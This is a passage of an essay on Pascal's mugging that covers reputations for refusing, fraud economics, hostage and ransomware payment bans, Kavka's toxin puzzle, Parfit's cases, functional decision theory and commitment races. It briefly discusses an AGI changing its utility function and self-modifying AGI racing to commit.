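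A machine might also avoid exploitation by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cares only about the number of paperclips. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.) A stranger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to rid it of paperclips unless the machine hands over a few resources. The machine would give in even if its credence in the stranger's claim were only 10⁻¹², so it might change its utility function to make giving in no longer worthwhile.

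Miller and colleagues argue that, in most cases, an AGI will make such a change to its utility function only if it expects to do better by its current function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of the function. They do not show that a mugging meets the first condition. Paying is the better choice by the machine's current function. Deterring liars would save it only a few resources, which count for almost nothing beside the paperclips at stake. The change is worth making only if it would deter enough people who could and would carry out the threat. If they would carry it out anyway, the change would make the machine refuse a bargain that it values.

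They also admit that it is hard to say exactly what the machine should refuse, since even a barista withholds a latte from anyone who won't pay $3.95. Deterrence also doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward and makes no threat. A machine that made itself unable to accept his offer would give up a bet that is good by its current utility function.

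## Repeated offers and the value of a reputation for refusing

Before they meet, Bostrom's mugger already knows how Pascal makes decisions, so Pascal has a reputation. If Pascal hands over his wallet and the news spreads, more strangers will come with similar offers, and most of them will be frauds.

Pascal may therefore have a reason to refuse even if he accepts every figure in the mugger's calculation. The strength of that reason depends on how many frauds his payments attract, and on whether a mugger can offset the resulting losses by promising more.

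### When a fraud bothers to ask

Suppose that asking costs a fraud c in time, effort and risk, and that he demands a sum D. If he thinks Pascal will pay with probability q, he asks whenever

q × D > c

If the wallet holds 10 livres and an attempt costs the mugger 1 livre, he will approach anyone he thinks has more than a 10% chance of paying. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, derives the same condition for online fraud. If only 1% of people will fall for a scam, approaching everyone is profitable only if the net gain from each success is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

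Few people hand over money when told about the Seventh Dimension, so a fraud who knows nothing about Pascal has little reason to try that story on him. Once Pascal is known to pay, q is close to 1, and the story is worth trying for anyone who values their evening at less than 10 livres. A being with real powers doesn't need his money, so his reputation for paying should attract few extra genuine offers. The genuine share, the fraction of offers that someone would honour, therefore falls.

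Suppose that Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is right for the offers he would have received anyway, which we can call the original offers. The table shows what happens if paying attracts extra frauds and he cannot tell them from the others:

| Extra frauds per original offer | Credence in each offer | Net value of paying for 10¹⁸ days | Promise that restores a surplus of 99 utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10⁻¹⁶ | +99 utils | 10¹⁸ days |
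| 10 | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about +8 utils | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ days |
| 99 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 | 10²⁰ days |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | about −0.9 utils | about 10²¹ days |
| 1 million | about 10⁻²² | about −1 util | about 10²⁴ days |

With 1,000 extra frauds for every original offer, Pascal gives up 1,001 wallets and expects 100 utils in return, an expected loss of 901 utils. Paying becomes worthwhile again if the mugger promises 10²¹ days instead of 10¹⁸.

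Pascal's reason to refuse depends on when the frauds arrive. If they are already here, the man in front of him is probably one of them, so his reason is epistemic. If they will come only because he pays today, his credence in today's offer is still 10⁻¹⁶, and his reason is strategic.

Someone known to pay can also expect bigger demands. On Pascal's original figures, he should be willing to give up anything worth less than 100 happy days, and a mugger who realises this will ask for much more than the wallet. That raises D, which attracts frauds who would not have bothered for 10 livres.

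The number of possible frauds is still limited. Suppose Pascal would ordinarily get one offer a day, but all eight billion people ask him for his wallet once a minute. The extra requests divide his credence by about 10¹³. A promise of 10³¹ days would still be worth about 87 utils, provided he had enough wallets to hand over. Enough frauds can make any particular promise a bad bargain, but a mugger can increase the promised reward more easily than the number of frauds can grow.

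### When a bigger promise no longer helps

If Pascal's utility is bounded, adding zeros to the promised reward eventually stops making an offer more attractive. Suppose no reward can be worth more than 10¹⁸ utils to him. Before the frauds arrive, the best possible offer is worth up to 100 utils, and he should take it. With 1,000 frauds for each original offer, even the best one is worth about a tenth of a util, and he should refuse them all. Neither the ceiling nor the frauds alone would have justified refusing. With a ceiling of 10²², it would take about a million frauds per original offer to justify refusing them all.

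Raising the promise also stops working if the share of genuine offers falls at least as fast as promises grow. A reputation for refusing does not ensure that the share falls this fast. If Pascal announces that he will consider only promises above 10²¹ days, the frauds will promise more than that, but the higher number gives no additional fraud a reason to come. Pascal would still need a separate argument, such as the leverage penalty, to show that it does.

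Finally, Pascal may have another use for the money with stakes on the same scale. The main example is a limited budget. Suppose that Pascal will receive ten original offers during his life, each promising V days, and that he can spare only ten wallets.

- If he can pay without anyone finding out, all ten wallets go to original offers. The expected reward is 10 × 10⁻¹⁶ × V, or V/10¹⁵.
- If everyone knows that he pays, about 10,010 people ask. He cannot tell them apart, so he picks ten at random. The expected reward is about 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ × V, or V/10¹⁸.

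If Pascal becomes known for paying, his expected reward falls by a factor of a thousand, whatever V is. If he had 10,010 wallets, he would lose 10,000 utils to frauds but would still pay every genuine mugger, and a large enough promised reward would outweigh that loss. With only ten wallets, paying a fraud can leave him with nothing for a genuine mugger, so the loss grows in proportion to the promised reward.

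This answers the question Russell's sequel left open, of how future offers could count against a payment that looks like a bargain. But it gives Pascal a reason to refuse only if he has a better use for the money. He may refuse a stranger in a crowded alley because he is saving the money for a less crowded one, where the same promise is more credible. If he would otherwise spend the 10 livres on dinner, a large enough promise outweighs the one happy day he would give up. A still larger promise outweighs an alternative with large but fixed stakes, such as medicine for three million children. So a limited budget can justify refusing any particular mugger, but an agent with unbounded utility is still looking for the best long shot to spend the money on.

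### How a reputation works

So far we have assumed that frauds know whether Pascal pays. Game theorists have asked how people could acquire a reputation for refusing when everyone knows that refusing leaves them worse off. The standard example is the chain-store paradox, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A firm has shops in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The firm could start a price war to frighten off later rivals, but each price war costs it more than sharing the market.

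The same problem arises for a shopkeeper who expects twenty strangers, one after another. Each stranger can walk past or demand 2 coins, and making the demand takes effort and risk that he would pay 1 coin to avoid. If the shopkeeper refuses, the stranger breaks a window that costs 3 coins to replace.

| | Stranger's gain | Shopkeeper's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger walks past | 0 | 0 |
| Stranger demands money and the shopkeeper pays | 1 | 2 |
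| Stranger demands money and the shopkeeper refuses | −1 | 3 |

It seems sensible to refuse the first few strangers so that the others stay away. Selten's argument against this starts from the end:

1. When the twentieth stranger comes, there is nobody left to impress. The shopkeeper pays 2 coins to save 3, so the stranger asks.
2. The nineteenth stranger knows that this will happen whatever the shopkeeper does now. Refusing him would deter nobody, so the shopkeeper pays him too.
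3. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth stranger, and so on back to the first. All twenty ask, and the shopkeeper loses 40 coins.

Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace this conclusion to common knowledge. Everyone knows that the shopkeeper prefers paying to losing a window, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Even if he had refused nineteen times, the last stranger would still expect to be paid. The argument also depends on there being a last stranger. If the series never ends, a threat to refuse everyone can be credible, although many other outcomes are possible.

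The result changes if, as Kreps and Wilson (1982) assume in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, the rivals think there is a small chance that the firm prefers to fight. In the shop example, suppose the strangers think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the shopkeeper is stubborn and would rather lose a window than pay. An ordinary shopkeeper now has a reason to refuse too. Refusing costs him 1 coin more than paying, but if he pays once, everyone learns that he is ordinary and every later stranger collects 2 coins.

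In Kreps and Wilson's solution with these payoffs, a stranger walks past if the chance that the owner is stubborn is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of strangers left, including himself. When the seventeenth stranger arrives, four are left, and (1/2)⁴ is 1/16, which is less than 1/10, so he and everyone before him walk past. The eighteenth asks, because with so few strangers left an ordinary shopkeeper would refuse him only a third of the time. Including the chance that the owner is stubborn, he has a 40% chance of being refused and gains 0.2 coins on average. If he is refused, the nineteenth stranger raises his estimate that the owner is stubborn from 10% to 25%, and is then indifferent between asking and walking past.

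An ordinary shopkeeper expects to lose 6 coins in total instead of 40, and in the first seventeen encounters he never has to refuse anyone. A smaller chance that he is stubborn is enough if the series is longer. If that chance is one in a thousand, strangers stay away as long as more than ten encounters remain. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, and the more he cares about the future.

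Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a more general result about a player who meets a long sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once and can see everything that happened before. Suppose the opponents assign some positive probability to his always following the strategy he would most like to commit to. If he is patient enough, then in every equilibrium he does at least almost as well as if he could make that commitment. The result needs changes when the players move in turn, because different strategies can produce the same observed actions. For example, if no stranger ever demands money, nobody finds out whether the shopkeeper would have refused.

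### When it pays to be known for refusing

The shopkeeper would like every stranger to walk past. Pascal has no such wish about every mugger, since an original offer is worth 99 utils by his own figures. To compare always paying with always refusing, let p be his credence in an original offer, V the promised reward in utils, and m the number of extra frauds that paying attracts for each one. Refusing everyone is better if

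m + 1 > p × V

For 10¹⁸ days at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, this means more than 99 extra frauds.

A policy of refusing has this effect only if people can observe it. In a dark alley only the mugger sees what Pascal does, and a fraud who fails may not tell anyone. People must also believe that the policy will last. A single refusal proves little if everyone thinks Pascal would give in to a larger promised reward.

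A reputation for refusing also deters people only if they act on their beliefs about who will refuse. Someone who can send the same message to a million people for nothing has no reason to leave out those who refuse, and Herley gives spam as an example of an attack that costs practically nothing. Nor will the reputation deter someone who profits from the request itself, for instance by getting attention. Finally, the policy should turn away few genuine offers, or at least none that are very valuable, which is hardest when V has no limit.

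Pascal can also accept some offers and refuse others. The mugger calls his deal "the best offer you are likely to see this year", and he may well be right if paying him attracts frauds. Pascal could accept it, expecting a surplus of 99 utils, and then refuse the less credible strangers who turn up afterwards. They would still waste his time, but refusing them is enough if his only concern is losing money to them.

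Pascal could do better still by paying at random. Suppose asking costs a fraud a tenth of what is in the wallet, and Pascal announces that he pays one stranger in eleven. Frauds would lose money on average by asking, so the policy attracts none. If genuine muggers keep coming at the old rate, Pascal still gains 99/11, or 9 utils, per original offer, while a person who refuses everyone gains nothing. If asking costs less, he has to pay less often, but as long as it costs something, he can still pay some strangers without attracting extra frauds. For someone with unbounded utility, the danger of attracting frauds therefore supports paying rarely but only weakly supports never paying.

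Threats fit the shopkeeper's story better. People would rather not meet Yudkowsky's stranger, whether or not his powers are real, so even someone who accepts his expected-value argument benefits from being left alone.

### Hostages and ransoms

Governments that refuse to bargain over hostages rely on the same idea. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, modelled when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. As Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the model in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that an attempt to take hostages fails. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain more than they lose. If they take hostages, the government either gives in or refuses.

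In this model, a pledge to refuse is fully effective only under four conditions:

- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- The government already knows what refusing will cost it.
- The terrorists gain only if the government meets their demands.
- The government spends enough on security to make attempts fail.

Sandler and Arce consider each of these doubtful in practice. What a government loses by refusing depends on who the hostages are, and a government that pledged sincerely may regret it once hostages are taken. The United States and Israel both had policies against negotiating, yet the Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was ready to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. Sandler and Arce think a country would need something like a constitutional amendment, or a heavy penalty for breaking the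 pledge, to make it hold.

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimates how much concessions encourage kidnapping. It compares three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions, using a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnappings to shift at dates not specified in advance. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) compares how past concessions, violent endings and deaths affected later kidnappings, and finds that concessions had the strongest effect.

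Nobody assigned these policies to countries at random, so other differences between the countries could account for part of the difference in kidnappings. For example, countries that pay may also send more aid workers and journalists to dangerous places. A policy of refusing also does not keep a country's citizens safe. Horner (2016) reports in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release about the research, that 84 Americans had been kidnapped since 2001, more than from any other country. Sandler attributes this to terrorists also taking Americans for publicity, though he thinks there would have been many more victims if the United States had paid.

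The estimates are large enough to matter to a government. Sandler describes a concession as "essentially trading one for one", because each hostage it frees leads to roughly one more kidnapping. Since neither hostage is worth a quadrillion times as much as the other, and the stakes are equal, even a modest response from kidnappers can decide whether the government should pay. The ransom money they gain is another reason not to pay.

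The same response would make little difference to Pascal. If paying a mugger attracted 0.87 extra frauds for each original offer, Pascal's credence would fall from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the promise of 10¹⁸ days would still leave a surplus of about 52 utils. More frauds might come, since telling a story in an alley is much easier than kidnapping someone, but the evidence from kidnapping does not support a figure like 1,000.

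### Banning payment by law

A law that forbids payment can make a promise to refuse easier to believe. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to release them. A hospital that cannot treat its patients has a strong reason to pay, even if it said beforehand that it would not. If paying is illegal, the attacker will get money only if the hospital is willing to break the law as well as go back on what it said.

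Britain is preparing such a law. On 3 December 2026 the government announced plans to ban schools, councils and hospitals from paying ransoms (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure. The government intends to include the ban in a forthcoming National Security Bill. It is not yet in force, so it offers no evidence about whether it will deter attackers.

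The government has dropped a proposal to make victims get a licence before paying. Organisations not covered by the ban can therefore still pay, and attackers may target them instead. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, but officials will hear about a payment only after the victim has made it. Security minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the government still lacked a full picture of ransomware incidents, which will make it harder to tell whether the ban works.

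A similar law against paying muggers would help Pascal if he fears attracting frauds, because it would be public and hard to reverse. But it would not give him a reason to think paying is a bad bargain. If he can get away with paying, a large enough promise outweighs any finite fine, just as it outweighs any finite number of frauds.

### Why a fraud might choose an implausible story

Herley explains why a fraud might prefer a story as implausible as one about the Seventh Dimension. Sending emails about a fortune in West Africa costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. He loses money on people who reply and later become suspicious. A ridiculous story puts most of these people off at the start, so those who do reply are more likely to pay.

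This matters most when potential victims are rare. In Herley's model, when there are a tenth as many potential victims, a scammer can end up finding less than a thousandth as many, because he must also be much more selective about whom he approaches. He therefore values any sign that a person will pay. Herley suggests that people who have fallen for one Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for another that offers to recover their lost money.

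The argument rests on a model of what would be profitable, and Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Most of the Nigerian emails might come from beginners who copy an easy, familiar format and earn very little, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the money.

If Herley is right, claiming magical powers is a good way for a mugger to find people like Pascal. People who dismiss tiny chances leave at once, so the mugger can spend his time on those who stay to discuss multiplying the chance by the reward. Pascal can therefore attract frauds without ever paying one, if he is known to take such calculations seriously. To deter them, he has to be known for refusing even when he cannot find a mistake in the arithmetic.

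Herley's victims differ from Pascal in what they believe. They pay because they think the fortune probably exists, and they would stop if they knew how few such emails are genuine. Pascal already assumes that almost every mugger is lying. An ordinary victim would learn from a thousand broken promises that such offers are rarely genuine, but Pascal would have expected those promises to be broken.

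## Threats, promises and precommitment in a single meeting

Pascal gives up a chance of a reward when he refuses Bostrom's mugger, whereas someone who refuses Yudkowsky's stranger risks a harm that would not have been at stake if the stranger had stayed away. A reputation for refusing can therefore help more against threats than against promises, because it can make the vast harm itself less likely.

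### When deterrence outweighs the stakes

Let T be the number of threats an agent meets, e the share of them that end in harm, D the size of the harm, and w the payment that each threatener demands. T and e may differ between someone who always refuses (r) and someone who always pays (p). Their expected losses are

refuser: Tᵣ × eᵣ × D

payer: Tₚ × eₚ × D + Tₚ × w

Someone who pays can suffer the harm too, because some threateners may take the money and carry out the threat anyway. As D grows, the payments stop mattering, and the better policy is whichever leads to fewer harms. If that policy is refusing, the mugger gains nothing by threatening more people.

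Suppose that someone known to pay would meet a million threats at $5 each. Only 100 come from people who can do what they say, and ten of those do it even after he pays. He therefore loses $5 million and suffers ten harms. If he were known to refuse, some of the 100 real threateners would stay away, and the rest would carry out their threats:

| Real threateners deterred | Harms to a refuser | Harms to a payer | Better policy |
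|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 5 | 10 | Refuse, whatever D is |
| 90 of 100 | 10 | 10 | Refuse, whatever D is |
| 80 of 100 | 20 | 10 | Pay if D is above $500,000 |
| None | 100 | 10 | Pay if D is above about $56,000 |

Driving away frauds saves money but prevents no harm. If refusing keeps away all 999,900 frauds and 80 of the real threateners, the refuser meets 20 threats instead of a million but suffers twice as many harms as the payer. The same is true when real threats are rarer. If only one threat in 10¹⁶ is real, the threshold in the third row rises from $500,000 to $5 × 10¹⁷, but the harm of 3^^^^3 deaths still easily exceeds it.

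The case for refusing depends on the payer's ten harms. If every real threatener kept his word after receiving the money, the payer would suffer no harms. A single threatener whom nobody could deter would then be enough to make paying the better policy once D exceeded $5 million.

Such a threatener is easy to imagine, because a being with powers from outside the Matrix has little use for five dollars. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post suggested that it might threaten people just to test them. Refusing to pay does not deter a threatener who doesn't want the money. But paying may not help either, because such a threatener may have no reason to spare anyone once paid.

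The calculation assumes that D is the same for every threat. If the threateners nobody can deter also threaten the most people, they can outweigh all the others.

### Why promises differ

Suppose instead that the million strangers make promises. Again 100 could deliver, and ten of those would break their word. If each reward is worth V, someone who pays all the strangers expects to gain 90 × V and spend $5 million, while someone who refuses neither gains nor loses anything. Paying is better if V is above about $56,000, and its advantage grows with V because the refuser's payoff doesn't depend on V. Refusing has a further drawback if the refuser's reputation keeps genuine muggers away.

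*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) describes a similar asymmetry from the other side of the bargain. On its account, a threat succeeds if the threatener never has to carry it out, while an assurance succeeds if it leads the other person to act and leaves the speaker with a promise that is a burden to keep. A threatener who foresees a refusal has a reason to say nothing, which is what his victim wants. A genuine promiser who foresees one also says nothing, but then Pascal gets no reward.

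The exception is a benefactor who would give Pascal the happy days for nothing, and who asks for the wallet only because he knows that Pascal pays. If Pascal were known to refuse, he would get the days for free. Nothing in Bostrom's dialogue suggests that the mugger is such a person.

### Committing before the meeting

So far the strangers have known in advance whether their victim will pay. In a single meeting with no witnesses and no later muggers, they cannot learn this from a record of past refusals. Like the shopkeeper facing his twentieth and last stranger, the victim loses less by paying than by refusing once he has heard the threat. A stranger who foresees this will make the threat.

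The economist Thomas Schelling thought that people in this position could gain by giving up some of their options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, without reading the book. He wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and that a person may defeat his opponent by burning the bridges behind him.

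If Pascal leaves his money at home in a time-locked strongbox, he can't hand it over tonight, whatever a stranger says. A stranger who wants the money and knows about the lock gains nothing by threatening him. But if the stranger learns about the lock only after making a threat he can't take back, Pascal can't prevent the harm by paying him.

The strongbox also prevents Pascal from buying dinner. Simply deciding to refuse would avoid this problem, if he could make that decision sincerely and the stranger could tell.

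### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 about whether people can form such intentions at will. In Gauthier's version, a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting damage. The scholar is very good at telling what people intend, and you keep the money whether or not you drink.

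By eight o'clock the money is either in your account or it isn't, so drinking the toxin can only make you ill. Kavka concluded that a rational person would know in advance that she would not drink it, and so could not form the intention to drink it.

Pascal has the same difficulty. His intention to refuse helps him only if it persuades the stranger not to make the threat. If the stranger makes it anyway, refusing can only bring about the threatened harm. And if Pascal knows he would give in at that point, he cannot sincerely intend to refuse.

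Gauthier thinks you should form the intention and then drink. He imagines the scholar would accept a machine as proof of your intention. You would spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and at eight a timer would release the toxin. For a million dollars, this would be worth doing. Making up your mind to drink would earn the same million without the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too.

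Kavka's defenders can agree that it would be useful to intend to drink, and still deny that drinking is rational when the morning comes. Gauthier replies that, on their account, a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get what she wants, and he prefers an account on which she does not. But the machine works because it takes away the morning's decision, so its usefulness does not show what you should do if you still have to decide.

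### Parfit's coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

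Gauthier once held that it was rational to keep the coconut and die, because it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit adjusted the story to meet this condition. In his version, ignoring threats saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has done the man more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still keep the coconut and die. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

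In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts does nothing further to discourage the robber, and Parfit sees no reason to call it rational just because it results from a useful state of mind.

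*Assure and Threaten* proposes a narrower test, that you should carry out a commitment only if you expect to end up better off than if you had made no commitment. Drinking the toxin passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a failed threat normally fails. Suppose a farmer threatens to let a shared lane decay if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it, and the neighbour stops anyway. If the farmer carries out the threat, he has no usable lane, whereas without the threat he would have maintained it alone. For this reason Gauthier gave up his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

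The same test counts against Pascal's resolution to refuse. Suppose the mugger threatens him anyway, and Pascal accepts the mugger's arithmetic. He then expects to lose far more by keeping the resolution than the five dollars he would have paid if he had never made it. So he should pay, and if he knows this beforehand, he cannot sincerely make the resolution.

Gauthier is more permissive when a commitment is part of a wider policy. A firm may rationally retaliate against a price-cutting rival at a loss, if its policy of retaliating has left it better off overall. But in a single meeting there are no earlier gains to offset the loss. Gauthier also excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would harm the threatener more, if carried out, than the whole policy could benefit them. He suggests that a policy of resisting threats may be rational, but does not work out when.

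Parfit and Gauthier therefore disagree about whether it is rational to drink the toxin, but both their views imply, for different reasons, that Pascal should pay once he has received a large enough threat.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Once the threat arrives, causal decision theory recommends paying, because that act then has the best effects. On other theories, he should judge the policy even at that point. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should regard its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which, if both work properly, give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. Likewise, an accurate prediction of an agent's decision matches that decision, so when the agent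 imagines deciding differently, it should imagine that the prediction was different too.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Under this theory, an agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best from the point of view it had before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares count Dai's work as a forerunner of their theory, and their preferred version also chooses between policies.

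*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes an advantage of functional decision theory over Schelling's method of restricting one's own options. Schelling's method usually requires a sacrifice and the chance to commit in time. An agent that follows functional decision theory and faces an accurate predictor acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, without any extra sacrifice.

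A causal decision theorist may not even want to commit in advance. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a blackmailer who releases a computer virus only when confident that the agent will pay, and whose confidence depends on what another instance of the agent would choose. The agent regards that choice as outside its control. If the other instance did not commit to refusing, the blackmail will come whatever the agent commits to, and the agent will want to be free to give in.

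Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their theory with a case of mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it got out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program herself once it is running. She predicts perfectly whether the victim would pay, and starts the program only if the victim would.

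A causal decision theorist who receives the demand pays $1,000 to save $1 million, which is why the blackmailer chose her. An agent that follows functional decision theory would refuse even after receiving the demand, because it compares a policy of paying, which costs $1,000, with a policy of refusing, under which the blackmailer never sends a demand.

The verdict changes when the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then has an expected cost of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, so the agent still refuses. At an error rate of 0.11% the expected cost is $1,100, and the agent pays. (The paper prints 0.011%, which would cost only $110.)

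Under the same rule, the agent pays if the stakes are high enough. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing has an expected cost of $1,800 if the information would do $2 million of damage. If the harm is 3^^^^3 deaths and utility is unbounded, any realistic error rate is high enough to favour paying. Functional decision theory therefore does not protect such an agent from a mugger who might mispredict its response. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid part of this problem by assuming that utilities are bounded in a way that keeps every expected utility finite.

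As in the earlier table, the agent can refuse at any stakes only if paying also carries enough risk of harm. If the program had a 1% chance of publishing the information even after payment, refusing would be better however much damage the information could do, because refusing carries only a 0.09% chance of harm.

Refusing is also right, whatever the stakes, if the policy does not affect the harm. In another of their cases, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1 million. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, recommends paying, because paying would mean that the house is sound. Causal and functional decision theory both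 recommend refusing, because her house is equally likely to have termites whatever her policy is, so paying only loses her $1,000.

### Is the mugging simply blackmail?

Some forum contributors think that these theories have already solved Pascal's mugging. They say that the mugging is blackmail and that the right policy is never to pay. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues, more cautiously, that Yudkowsky's problem disappears if you commit to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides, but that Bostrom's problem remains.

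Even the careful version assumes too much about the stranger. The blackmailer with the computer program finds out what her victim would do and acts accordingly, but Yudkowsky's stranger just makes his demand. If he makes it of everyone he meets, a policy of refusing does not reduce the number of threats. Suppose half the real threateners choose victims who will pay, the other half choose at random, and all of them spare those who pay. A refuser then avoids threats from the first group, but those from the second are still enough to make paying better when D is large.

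Bostrom's offer also passes the post's test for a good trade. If the mugger is genuine, he gets 10 livres and Pascal gets 10¹⁸ happy days, so both benefit. Suppose the mugger predicts perfectly and approaches only people who will pay. By Pascal's figures, a policy of paying is then worth 99 utils and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under functional decision theory, Pascal should pay unless that policy would attract enough frauds to cancel the gain.

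Under policy-based theories, it can be rational to pay even when you know you will get nothing back. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid after tails. Updateless decision theory implies that you should pay even after you see the coin land tails, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

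### Where a threat ends and an offer begins

If your rule is to ignore threats and accept offers, you need a way to tell them apart. One common method is to compare what will happen if you refuse with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the other person had never approached you, or what you have a right to expect from him. People disagree about which baseline is correct.

Suppose a stranger says, "My simulation ends tonight, and everyone in it will die. For five dollars I'll keep it running." This is an offer to save lives when compared with what would have happened tonight without him, but it is a threat to kill if he owes the people he created a chance to go on living. The price and the number of lives are the same either way.

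Gauthier's definition does not settle such cases. If a farmer tells his neighbour, "If you don't help with my harvest, I won't help with yours", he is not making a threat, although the neighbour would rather cooperate than harvest alone. For Gauthier, a threatened act must also be inappropriate on prudential, moral or legal grounds. He considers only the prudential grounds, so a threat is something that would leave the threatener worse off if he carried it out. By that standard, a stranger who would enjoy killing the people in his simulation is not threatening anyone.

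Functional decision theory needs no definition of a threat. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a second case with the same sums of money, which comes from Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if he can tell that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. She values her life at $1 million. If the driver and the blackmailer both read her correctly, her policies have these results:

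| | She would refuse | She would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Dies in the desert, losing $1,000,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| Blackmailer | Loses nothing | Loses $1,000 |

Under functional decision theory, she should pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. Her choice depends on what each would do if she were someone who refuses, so she does not have to decide whether the driver is making an offer or threatening to abandon her.

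Pascal does not have this information about his stranger. If the simulation will end tonight unless someone pays, the stranger is like the driver. If he would have left it running when he expected Pascal to refuse, he is like the blackmailer. He can use the same words in both cases, and when the stakes are vast, a small chance that he is like the driver may be enough to favour paying.

### When both sides commit

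The mugger can use Schelling's tactic as well. He might build a machine that he cannot switch off and that will kill unless it receives five dollars. Pascal's best response is to pay if he sees the machine before he has locked his strongbox, but if the mugger sees the locked strongbox first, his best response is not to build the machine. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the box stays shut and the machine kills.

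*The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes this danger in general terms. Consequentialists want to make commitments as soon as possible, but committing too soon can be disastrous. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care, for instance, whether someone's past malice created the options they now face. Such an agent will pay a mugger who has deliberately made himself unable to back down, as long as paying is now the better option. Kokotajlo suggests that people who build artificial general intelligence and let it modify itself may be creating a race to make commitments.

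Suppose the harm is a million times as bad as the payment. If there is more than a one in a million chance that both sides will commit blindly, Pascal would do better to remain someone who pays. As the harm grows without limit, the highest chance of this at which he would still do better to commit to refusing shrinks towards zero.

He also needs a policy for muggers who have made themselves impossible to deter. Paying them gives other muggers a reason to make themselves impossible to deter too. Refusing removes that reason, but he will suffer the harm from any mugger who was impossible to deter from the start.

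*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent could resist the other side's influence by committing itself before simulating that side. In April 2025 the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might prevent a disaster when the two sides' commitments conflict only slightly.

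### Resolve that nobody can see

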